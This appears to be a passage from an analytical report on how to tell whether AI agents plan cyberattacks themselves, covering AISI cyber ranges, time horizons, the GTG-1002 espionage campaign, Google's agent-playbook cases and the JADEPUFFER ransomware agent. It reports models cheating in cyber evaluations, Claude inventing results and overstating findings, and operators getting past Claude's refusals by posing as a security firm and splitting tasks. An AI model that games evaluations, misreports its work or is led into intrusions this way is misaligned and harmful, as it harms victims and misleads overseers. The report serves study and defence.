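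AISI has also tested models on a system not built as a puzzle. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for security mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones. The objection about planted flaws therefore doesn't apply here. However, the staff worked alongside the models, so the exercise provides less evidence about what a model would decide alone.

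The ranges also leave some of the five planning decisions to people:

| Decision | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | AISI | AISI |
| The target | AISI chooses the network, the model chooses among its machines | The same |
| The order of stages | The model, along a route that AISI planted | The model, with no planted route |
| When to change course | The model | The model |
| When to stop | Largely settled by the goal and the budget | The same |

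A perfect score on either range therefore doesn't show whether a model would choose a sensible victim or abandon an attack at the right time. The model could plan the steps in between very well and still depend on a person for those two decisions.

Cheating also makes scores less reliable. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the flag by a shortcut may not have carried out the attack its score implies, so evaluators need to check how it got the flag before they count the run as a planned intrusion.

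### Time horizons

A range gives results for one network. To follow progress across many tasks, researchers estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) borrows this method from METR, a research non-profit that applies it mainly to software engineering. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, which researchers either measure or ask experts to estimate. They then run the model on all the tasks, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

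A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 3 hours, 2 to 1 at 90 minutes, and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, at 45 minutes. Its 80% horizon is therefore 45 minutes.

The firm Lyptus Research uses the 50% standard and tested ten professional security experts. It found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, and the faster rate multiplies them by about 4.3 in a year.

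AISI prefers the 80% standard and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends. AISI cannot tell whether these results reflect a faster trend or a single jump.

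AISI cannot measure these models' time horizons precisely. The longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks no longer show where the model would start to fail. AISI also has few human timings for those six, and for most of the suite it relies on experts' guesses of how long the tasks take.

The token budget can affect a model's measured ability as much as the choice of model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers re-ran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Part of the gain may be luck, because re-running only the failed tasks can raise the score but cannot lower it. For example,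 a model that solves a task half the time will solve it three times out of four if it gets a second attempt after a failure.

A long horizon need not mean strategic planning. Translating a 600-page novel takes months but little planning, because the translator can work through the pages in order. Some long security tasks are probably like this. Working out what a program does without seeing its source code can take an expert a whole day, mostly spent on patient reading, and a model that reads quickly can do it without deciding anything about the course of an attack. AISI says that horizons offer "a measure of AI autonomy", which is fair in that nobody helps the model during the task. But the tasks are self-contained and come with a target, so they mainly test tactical execution. To test planning, researchers could compare tasks that take experts equally long but contain different numbers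 of dead ends. If a model did well on tasks with few dead ends and badly on those with many, its horizon would overstate its ability to plan.

### Which human work a model replaces

A time horizon counts an hour of any kind of work equally. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead developed a bottleneck analysis to identify which demanding part of an attack a model takes over from people. A bottleneck is a stage where attackers struggle to progress and defenders have the best chance of stopping them.

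Rodriguez and colleagues start with a collection of typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. For each stage of each attack, they consider how much time, labour and specialist knowledge human attackers need, and how hard the stage is to repeat across many targets. They then design tests for the demanding stages and combine the effort saved into an overall score, possibly giving more weight to common attacks. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, for example, can take highly skilled people months, so a model that did it in a day would change what attackers can attempt far more than one that saved them five minutes on a deceptive email.

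In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. Those scores are now out of date, but the method is still useful because it can show where the bottleneck has moved. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that require evading detection, the two scored 52% and 51%. If those tests resemble real attacks, breaking into further machines has become easy for AI, and the main difficulty is now staying unnoticed. Rodriguez and colleagues had warned in 2025 that evaluators were paying too little attention to evasion.

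Bottleneck analysis mainly measures uplift. A model can take over the most laborious stage of an attack while a person still makes every decision. The analysis is evidence of planning by the model only when the human work it replaces was itself planning. Rodriguez and colleagues propose one measure that comes close to this, which is to judge how much knowledge an attacker still needs by how complex the prompts must be. If a prompt that once had to set out each stage now needs only a single sentence about the goal, the plan must be coming from the model or its scaffold.

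### Experiments that would isolate planning

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, which are individual tasks, and failed every run of Zero Energy. Sol may have failed because it could carry out individual steps but not plan. Zero Energy's steps may also have been harder, since solving it took new techniques. Comparing scores from different tests can't tell these explanations apart, but three kinds of experiment could.

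One method is to give the model the plan in some runs and withhold it in others. The figures below are invented to show what the results would look like.

| | Success without a plan | Success with an expert's plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 80% | It carries out steps well but plans badly |
| Agent B | 20% | 25% | It struggles with the steps themselves |
| Agent C | 80% | 80% | It plans this attack about as well as the expert |

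Agent C might also have faced an attack with only one sensible order of stages, which would take little planning. Researchers could test whether it can plan by giving it a plan with a mistake in it. An agent that plans should abandon the flawed plan once the evidence contradicts it, while one that only follows instructions will carry on or get stuck.

Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, already allows this comparison. Evaluators can run it with "subtask guidance", which breaks a challenge into smaller questions and so supplies part of the plan. Irregular reports that the best scores without guidance rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. This rise doesn't show that planning improved, because a model that became better at the individual steps would also score higher without guidance. The gap between guided and unguided scores for the same model would be more informative,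 but Irregular gives only the unguided scores.

Researchers can also hold the model fixed and change the scaffold. They might first run the model in a scaffold that lists the stages of an attack and moves it from one to the next, and then in a bare loop with the same tools. If success collapsed in the bare loop, the model may have depended on the scaffold for some of the planning, or only for memory. To distinguish these, a third version should keep the memory and remove the rules about stages. Without such a comparison, a rise in scores is hard to interpret. For example, success on Irregular's hardest tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% a few months later, which Irregular attributes to better reasoning, better training data, and changes in scaffolds and tools.

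In AISI's results on The Last Ones, the planning is easier to attribute to the models because the simple scaffold could have done little of it. AISI's two posts on the range do not report how the same models perform with a more elaborate scaffold. A large gain would suggest that planning, memory or both were still limiting the models.

The most direct test is to restart an agent many times from the same saved moment, with one finding changed in half of the restarts, and compare what it does next. Researchers let the agent work until it faces a choice, then save the simulated network and the agent's record of the run. Suppose an agent that has found a weakness in the mail server attacks that server in 15 of 20 unaltered restarts, but in only 4 of 20 when researchers remove the weakness and edit the record to match. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from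 about 29 to 81, so the finding almost certainly influenced the choice.

Altering what the model finds tests the third condition for calling a decision its own, that the decision would have differed had the findings differed. The test needs a control because a language model may react to any change in what it reads. Researchers should also alter something irrelevant, such as the name of a printer, and check that the choice stays roughly the same. They also need to know which options the model had at that point. Irregular builds its CyScenarioBench scenarios around attack trees, diagrams that record what each step requires and depends on. A researcher could use such a tree to close one branch and see whether the model finds another or keeps trying the one that no longer works.

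## Shares of work and human approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign

Investigators can't rerun a real intrusion from a saved point, so they have to work out who planned it from the traces it left. The dispute over GTG-1002 shows how hard this is. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes works for the Chinese state, and the name is also used for the group's campaign.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned the accounts it had identified, warned affected organisations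 and worked with the authorities.

The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code, the programming tool that RAND later used in its re-test. The scaffold connected Claude to ordinary security software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators posed as employees of a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. They also gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

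An attack began when a person specified a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one and reported to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems, searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. It kept records throughout, so operators could resume after a break or pass the work to someone else. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

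According to the report, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic wrote in its shorter announcement that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented case of a large cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention.

### Who made the five planning decisions

Anthropic's account contains enough detail to sort much of the work under the five planning decisions.

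| Decision | What people did | What Claude or the scaffold did |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Sought intelligence, and hid this from Claude | Nothing |
| The target | Chose the organisations | Claude picked out valuable systems, databases and accounts inside them |
| The order of stages | Approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, and the use of stolen passwords to go further | The scaffold moved the attack from stage to stage, and Claude worked through the steps within each |
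| When to change course | Could refuse or redirect at each approval point | Claude fitted its code to the weaknesses it found, and the scaffold adjusted later requests to earlier results |
| When to stop | Decided what data to take and keep | Nothing that Anthropic reports |

People clearly chose the aim and the organisations. Claude's choice among machines inside a network resembles what models do in AISI's cyber ranges.

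Some of what Anthropic calls independent work took little planning. For example, Claude determined which stolen passwords gave access to which services, but a simple script can do that by trying every password on every service. Spotting the most valuable databases is better evidence of a decision, because Claude had to judge what the data was worth, but the operators may have told it what kind of data they wanted.

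There is the least evidence about decisions to change course or stop. Anthropic gives no example of Claude abandoning a failed line of attack for a different one. Most of the roughly 30 attempts failed, so either the human operators or Claude gave up on those targets, or the attempts continued until Anthropic closed the accounts. Knowing which happened would reveal more about Claude's planning than the percentage of the work it did.

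### The denominator problem

AI's share of the work depends on what one counts as the total. Anthropic's report says that AI did 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". Those percentages share the same total only if all the effort was tactical. The announcement applies the 80 to 90% figure to "the campaign". Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* later reported that the group had used the model "to plan and execute" that share of the effort.

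The same number came to cover planning the steps as well as carrying them out, but a model can do 90% of the tactical work, or all of it, without making any of the strategic decisions.

The report includes two timed examples that show how much Claude's share of the work depends on the choice of denominator. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness in a target, writing and testing code to exploit it, breaking in and looking around. The human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

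Claude's share of the time could range from 60 ÷ (60 + 10) = 86%, if its shortest run went with the longest review, to 240 ÷ (240 + 2) = 99%, if its longest run went with the shortest review. If longer runs needed longer reviews, the share was about 96 or 97%.

In the second example, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. Anthropic also lists the steps in each example, so readers can count steps instead of minutes.

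| What one counts | Claude's share, break-in | Claude's share, database |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 86 to 99% | 86 to 99% |
| Listed steps | 14 of 16, or 88% | 9 of 11, or 82% |
| Approvals to proceed | 0% | 0% |

Counting steps gives figures within Anthropic's range, but this may be a coincidence. Anthropic says it based its estimate on an analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" but does not explain the calculation. A count of steps also depends on how finely one divides the work. Anthropic lists scanning the target's systems as one step, but if the target had 500 machines and each scan counted separately, Claude's share of the steps in the break-in would rise from 88% to more than 99%.

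People gave 100% of the approvals in GTG-1002, as they would in any operation that requires human approval. This shows that they could have stopped the attack, but not who came up with the plan they approved.

A more useful way to measure Claude's share of the planning would be to list the points where the attack could have gone differently and record who or what determined the outcome of each. Suppose there were 20 such points, and people decided 5, rules in the scaffold determined 9 and Claude decided 6. Claude's share of the planning would then be 30%, even if it did 99% of the work by time. Nobody has published such a list for GTG-1002, and some decisions would deserve more weight than others. Choosing a government agency as the victim, for example, matters more than choosing which of two similar servers to examine first.

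### What the approvals were worth

Anthropic mentions five decisions that people made: choosing the target, approving exploitation, authorising the use of stolen passwords to reach other systems, authorising access to especially sensitive systems, and deciding what data to take and keep. This fits the estimate of four to six decision points if "campaign" means an attack on a single organisation. On that reading, attacks on 30 organisations would have needed 120 to 180 decisions in total, though attacks that failed early would have needed fewer.

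An approval can involve real direction or very little thought. Two minutes is enough to read a summary and agree to it, but hardly enough to redesign an attack. The operator might still have designed the attack beforehand and needed only a quick check that it was going to plan.

The number of refusals would help show how much the approvals mattered. If the operators had considered 150 requests and refused none, the true refusal rate would probably be below about 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ 150). That would suggest Claude's proposals usually determined what happened next, but it could also mean that the scaffold only allowed proposals the operators had already decided to accept.

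Operators' edits to Claude's proposals would reveal more about who planned the attacks than their refusals would. An operator who regularly told Claude to leave one system alone and try another was doing part of the planning, even if the log recorded each exchange as an approval. Anthropic does not report refusals or edits.

### How many attacks one person could oversee

Human operators can greatly increase the number of attacks they run while keeping control of them. In the break-in example, Claude worked for 6 to 120 times as long as the operator (60 ÷ 10 to 240 ÷ 2), so one person could oversee roughly 6 to 120 such operations at once if review were the only limit. If longer runs needed longer reviews, the range would narrow to 24 to 30, close to the number of organisations that GTG-1002 attacked.

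The scale of the campaign is weak evidence that people had handed over the planning to the AI, because a single operator could in principle have approved every break-in.

Estimating throughput uplift requires knowing how long the same people would have taken without AI, so the 6 to 120 range is not an estimate of it. Anthropic says the work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time" but gives no figure. If an operator needed ten hours for a break-in with ordinary scanners and scripts, but only ten minutes of review with Claude, the uplift could be as high as 60 (600 minutes ÷ 10 minutes). If the operator needed only one hour with ordinary tools, the uplift could be at most 6.

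The model's mistakes reduce the number of attacks that one person can oversee. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully. If checking added 20 minutes per operation to the times in the example, one person could oversee only 2 to 11 operations at once.

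Software could have done some of that checking. Trying a password takes almost no time, and the operators had tools for confirming automatically that an exploit had worked. It is harder for software to check whether a stolen document is really secret, so the extra human time probably varied a lot between tasks.

### Request rates

Claude's request rate is one of two patterns that Anthropic offers as evidence of its independence. At its peak, Claude handled thousands of requests, often several per second. (The announcement originally said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later.) The full report says that this tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance".

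The tempo shows that nobody was typing each request and reading each reply, which is evidence of automation. But ordinary network scanners also send many messages per second by following a fixed procedure.

These requests went to a language model, whereas a scanner sends its messages to the target. But a short script can call a language model just as quickly. A script that sent Claude 3,000 stolen files at three per second, with the same question about each, would finish in under 17 minutes. It would produce the same peak request rate even though Claude had no influence on what happened next.

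Parallel work also raises the request rate. If 30 agents each made one request every ten seconds, together they would make three per second, which would look impossibly fast for one person even though each agent was working at a moderate pace. A slow rate would not rule out autonomy, because an agent might spend an hour on a single long scan and then make an important decision about the result.

Investigators could learn about planning from these requests only by following one agent at a time and checking whether each request depended on the result of the one before. A count of requests per second does not include that information.

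### Data read and text written

The other pattern is that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text. Anthropic concludes that Claude was analysing stolen information itself rather than writing explanations for people. This is plausible because someone who uses a chatbot as an adviser usually asks short questions and gets long answers.

However, agents tend to read more than they write whatever the task, because the model typically receives the record of all previous steps again at each new step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens of results and 200 tokens of the agent's own text. It writes 10,000 tokens in total but reads about 1.47 million, or 147 times as many. Anthropic may have excluded this repeated text from its comparison, but it does not say so.

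The same imbalance between input and output would appear if a person asked for a one-page summary of a thousand stolen pages and then read it. In Anthropic's own database example, Claude finished by writing a summary report, which the operator reviewed before deciding what to take. The imbalance therefore suggests that nobody read most of the raw data, but it doesn't show how closely people followed the conclusions.

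It also doesn't show who planned the attack. The volume of data a model reads would be the same whether a person told it to read a million stolen records or it decided to on its own.

### The critics and the replies

Several experts doubted the 80 to 90% figure when it appeared. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the campaign looked like a hybrid, in which AI did the work under human direction. She argued that the AI made up passwords and needed manual correction, which fit "advanced automation" better than autonomy. She also said existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient.

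The invented results are good evidence that Claude was unreliable, but weaker evidence that it wasn't planning, since an agent can choose its own plan and carry it out badly. The invented results matter more for judging how much Claude sped up the attacker, who loses time on every false result.

Mitrokotsa's comparison with existing scripts is partly right. Anthropic itself says the operation relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and scripts could have run many of those. But conventional scripts are much less able to write code for a newly discovered weakness or judge the intelligence value of a database. Measuring how much these abilities added would require running the same scaffold with and without a language model.

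She also said that chaining complex phases of an attack together without human validation remained difficult. Later tests support her claim for the models of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months after the campaign, never completed The Last Ones, an undefended AISI range. An earlier Claude model would probably have needed help from people or from the scaffold to complete a comparable attack. The newest models have completed harder ranges alone, so her claim no longer holds in general.

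Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought much of the story was plausible but probably overstated. He found some details convincing, including the false results and the low number of successful intrusions. He also thought the campaign was concerning even if Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's autonomy, because widely available AI tools make espionage easier. That is a reasonable view of the danger, but it is about AI helping human attackers, not AI planning attacks independently.

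Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, goes further, claiming that people made every strategic decision. His article is unreliable on this case because it wrongly describes the operation as simulated and the model as specially trained for attacks. He is right that people chose the targets. He also says that the model never decided how to respond to unexpected defences, but Anthropic's report doesn't describe any such response, by Claude or by a person.

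The report's lack of detail is a more serious problem. It contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own systems. It also does not explain how Anthropic arrived at the 80 to 90% figure. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry for the campaign, but the entry follows Anthropic's account and is not independent confirmation.

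In Anthropic's defence, it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, and publishing some details might have helped other attackers or exposed victims. In any case, indicators of compromise would mainly confirm that the intrusions happened. A sequence of prompts, results and approvals, with names removed, would be far more useful for judging who planned them.

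Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how readers see the case. It sells the model that the attackers used, and the report recommends that security teams try AI for defence, so a story about a very capable Claude could help sales. But the report also reveals that attackers deceived Claude with a simple cover story and that Claude invented results. These admissions could hurt sales, which makes it more believable that the campaign happened largely as Anthropic describes. They lend less support to the 80 to 90% figure, because a high figure makes Claude look powerful.

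Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia University and NYU, gave the main reply to the sceptics. He agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial, but told Live Science that critics who focused on this were missing the point. He was worried because the orchestration seemed to be "largely self-driven by the AI".

### Where the plan was held

Orchestration here means dividing an attack into tasks, assigning them and deciding what comes next. If Claude did this, it did a large part of the planning, but Anthropic's report supports two different answers about whether it did.

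One passage describes Claude as the orchestration system, which breaks a complex attack into tasks for other copies of Claude. The next describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system, where separate orchestration logic tracks the attack, manages the transitions between phases and combines the results. The announcement gives a third account, in which the attackers themselves broke the attacks into small tasks.

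These descriptions can all be true at once. The operators may have written software with a fixed list of phases, and within each phase one copy of Claude may have divided the work among the others. In that case, the operators decided the order of the phases and Claude decided the order of the smaller steps. Alternatively, Claude may have proposed each new phase while the software only recorded progress, in which case Claude did much more of the planning.

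The operators hid the malicious purpose from Claude by giving it tasks that looked innocent in isolation. A copy that sees only a request to test one password can't plan a campaign. But a copy that coordinated the others would have seen more, and it could have planned most of the attack while treating it as a legitimate security test, because such tests go through many of the same stages.

The scaffold's code would reveal much about who decided the order of the attack's steps. A rule that exploitation follows reconnaissance once an operator approves would mean that the operators had fixed that part of the order. If the code contained only a goal, a set of tools and a place to store notes, Claude probably chose the order.

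Investigators without the code could compare the attacks on different organisations. A fixed list of phases would produce much the same order every time, while a model that was planning should sometimes skip or rearrange phases to suit what it found. An order that never changed would not prove that the list was fixed, because the targets might have been alike or Claude might have learned a standard order in training.

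### Google's case of agents with playbooks

A later case, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, shows the role of written plans more clearly. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026, apparently for money. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials. The theft took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

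The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and switched between network addresses without manual intervention. However, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that they worked from "preconfigured" instruction files, and Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the files described how to carry out different parts of the campaign.

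If the playbooks set out the order of stages, the agents did not choose it. Switching addresses could also have followed a prewritten rule, such as moving to a new address whenever the target blocked the old one. Fixing unforeseen problems is better evidence that the agents made decisions, though they may have decided only how to complete a step rather than what to attempt next.

It is less clear who wrote the playbooks. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* says a person wrote the prompt and the agent instructions, but this is the outlet's wording, not a quotation from Google. The attacker also used the chatbot to plan and build the campaign, so a model may have drafted some of the instructions. That model could have contributed more to the plan than the agents that later carried it out. The attacker's conversation with the chatbot would show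 what each proposed and how much the attacker changed.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker had broken into the cloud systems before assembling the agents, so the six-hour figure may not include the initial intrusion. It may also leave out time spent preparing the playbooks. The figure does not measure uplift, because there is no time for the same attacker working without AI to compare it with. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers considered the campaign significant because of how quickly and independently the agents coordinated existing techniques.

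Fewer human approvals don't necessarily mean that an AI is more autonomous, because an attacker can remove an approval point by writing the decision into a playbook. For instance, an operator who always agrees to use a stolen password that works can replace the approval with a rule to use any such password. The number of human approvals then falls to zero, although the operator still made the decision. Published accounts of Google's case mention no approval points during the credential theft, whereas GTG-1002 had several per target, so the agents in Google's case look more autonomous than Claude did on that measure.

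Some attackers don't need to write the plan themselves. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that several groups now use open-source agent frameworks made for legitimate security testing. Any fixed order of stages in such a framework comes from its developers, who have no part in the attack. One espionage group with links to China wanted the model to make more of the decisions. It used Google's model Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about it and act in unpredictable environments, but the group got no further than trying to build it.

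In September, Google said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. CyberInsider interprets this more narrowly, as covering only systems that both find previously unknown flaws and exploit them from start to finish. In November, Google reported its first sighting of attackers who had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, with no human involved.

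Google found exploit_agent, a framework that used several language models, on a server that its operator had left exposed. According to Help Net Security, the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit for that flaw, and runs it without needing human approval.

This framework goes further than GTG-1002 in removing people from the operation, but it appears to follow a fixed sequence, which its builder probably chose. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit may take great technical skill and still be tactical execution. The victims suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person may also have influenced the choice of targets. It would be more informative to see what the framework does after an exploit fails. A fixed sequence would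 move on to the next item or repeat itself, while an agent that was planning would use the failure to choose a different approach.

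## Trial and error as a sign of independent adaptation

Changes between attempts, and whether the earlier failure explains them, matter more as evidence of planning than persistence does. Persistence alone is not evidence of it, since attack software of every kind makes repeated attempts.

### Four responses to failure

Suppose an online shop rejects a customer's payment. The customer can do one of four things:

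- **Repeat.** Send the same payment again, in case the fault was temporary.
- **Vary.** Try each of the other cards in their wallet.
- **Diagnose.** Read the error message, notice that the billing address is out of date and correct it.
- **Abandon.** Give up on cards and pay by bank transfer.

When a step fails, an attacker can repeat it, vary it, diagnose the failure or abandon the approach. A scanner repeats a request that got no answer, and a password-guessing program varies its guess thousands of times. Neither needs a language model, so repetition and variation are not evidence of planning. Diagnosis is relevant to planning because an attacker has to know why a step failed to judge whether it is worth pursuing. Abandoning an approach is directly relevant because deciding when to change course is one of the five planning decisions.

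Varied commands in a log can look much like the result of diagnosing earlier failures. *MazeRunner* (2026) describes a system for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One of its agents turns a well-defined task into scripts and systematically tries different settings or passwords. That could leave dozens of different commands in the log, each following a failure, even if the agent never worked out why any attempt failed.

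One way to tell adaptation from a preset series of attempts is to check whether the change fits the error. If a server returns an error about the format of a date and the next command changes only that format, the agent probably used the message. If the next command also changes the username, the agent may just be trying the next entry on a list.

Even a correct diagnosis can be purely tactical. For example, an agent that fixes a spelling mistake in its own code has found a fault without changing its plan.

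### Learning rates

To measure whether an attacker improves after failing, researchers need to know h(k), its chance of success at attempt k given that the previous k − 1 attempts failed. The learning rate is the change in h(k) from one attempt to the next. It is unrelated to the learning rate in machine learning, which is a training setting. Here, the agent learns during the attack from what it reads and records, while the model stays the same.

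If the attacker learns nothing, h(k) stays at some constant value p. The chance of failing k independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, about 65% of attackers who learned nothing would get in within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), so eventual success alone does not show learning.

Suppose another attacker also starts at 10% but gains 5 percentage points after each failure. Its chance of getting in within five attempts is 68%, compared with 41% for the attacker who learns nothing. Researchers could see that difference across many runs, but not in a single one.

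To estimate h(k), researchers take the runs that failed k − 1 times and continued, and calculate the share that succeeded on the next attempt. Fewer runs remain as k grows. Of 100 runs with a constant 10% chance of success per attempt, only about 39 would reach a tenth attempt. If 4 of those 39 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 24%, so researchers could not tell whether the attacker's chance of success had doubled.

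Detecting learning therefore takes many runs. If the chance of success rose steadily from 10% at the first attempt to 20% at the fifth, researchers would need about 300 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. AISI ran each model only about ten times on its ranges, which was enough to show that some models could finish but would be far too few to detect a rise of this size.

### Targets that differ

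The calculation so far assumes that every target is equally hard to break into. Real targets differ, and the attacker breaks into the easy ones first, so the remaining targets are harder on average.

Suppose each attempt has a chance p = 0.2 of success against half the targets, and nobody can breach the other half. The observed chance of success on the first attempt is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. After five attempts on each target, 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 16.4% of the original targets are breachable but not yet breached, and 50% are targets that nobody can breach. Breachable targets now make up 16.4 ÷ 66.4 ≈ 25% of those remaining, so the observed chance of success on the sixth attempt is about 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%.

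| Attempt | Breachable share of remaining targets | Observed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 9% |
| 3 | 39% | 8% |
| 4 | 34% | 7% |
| 5 | 29% | 6% |
| 6 | 25% | 5% |

The attacker seems to get worse but has not changed at all.

This selection effect can also hide a large amount of learning. Suppose the observed chance of success in the same example stayed at 10% on every attempt. After five attempts, the attacker would have breached 41% of all targets, leaving 59% unbreached. Only 50% of all targets are breachable, so just 9% would be breachable and not yet breached. To succeed against 10% of the unbreached targets on the sixth attempt, the attacker would have to breach 5.9% of all targets, which is 65% of the breachable ones left. Its chance against a breachable target would have risen from 20% to 65% with no change in the observed chance.

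Giving up on targets can bias the curve in the other direction. If someone removed every unbreachable target from the list after the first failure, the observed chance of success would double to 20% on the second attempt, even though the attacker had become no better at breaking in. Dropping those targets shows good judgement by the agent about when to stop if the agent recognised that they were hopeless, but not if a person crossed them off.

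Researchers therefore need to know why each attempt ended. *CTFusion* (2026) reports this for 3,024 attempts at a set of hacking challenges, counting each full run by an agent as one attempt.

| How the attempt ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the challenge | 158 | 5% |
| The agent reached the spending limit of about $3 | 1,296 | 43% |
| The agent decided that the challenge was unsolvable | 700 | 23% |
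| The test environment failed | 870 | 29% |

Only the 700 attempts in the third row ended because the agent decided to stop. Most of these decisions were probably mistaken, because people design such challenges to have a solution. The environment failures are not evidence of the agent's ability, and excluding them raises the success rate from 5% to 7%.

In a test, researchers can solve the selection problem by running the agent on the same targets with and without memory of its failures, and comparing the share of targets it breaches within, say, ten attempts. In the runs without memory, they wipe the agent's memory and restore the target after each failure. If the agent breaches 85% of targets with memory and 65% without it, the record of earlier failures must have helped. These shares are safer to compare than the success rates on the tenth attempt alone, because by then the two sets of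 runs may have different targets left.

### Improvement without diagnosis

A program's success rate can rise simply because it keeps track of what has failed. Suppose a login has ten possible passwords. A program that picks one at random each time always has a 1 in 10 chance, but one that rules out each failed password has a 1 in 10 chance on the first attempt, 1 in 9 on the second and 1 in 2 on the ninth, and is certain to succeed if it reaches the tenth.

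This program has a positive learning rate throughout, even though it follows a fixed list and never works out why anything failed. The learning rate measures whether failures make later success more likely. To find out whether the attacker diagnosed a fault or changed its plan, investigators also have to look at what it changed.

### JADEPUFFER

The best-documented recovery in a real attack comes from *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), by the director of threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig. *JADEPUFFER* describes what Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation run by an AI agent. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand money to restore it. Sysdig calls the operator JADEPUFFER. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records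 and left a ransom note.

During the attack, the agent created an administrator account that didn't work.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the account |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried a default login and prepared a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and rebuilt it, using a different method to encode the password |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

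The agent produced corrected code 31 seconds after the failed login and logged in successfully 11 seconds later. Clark thinks the original encoding program was probably unavailable, so the account had been created with a blank password record. He considers the agent's recovery from the failed login the most precise evidence of its autonomy.

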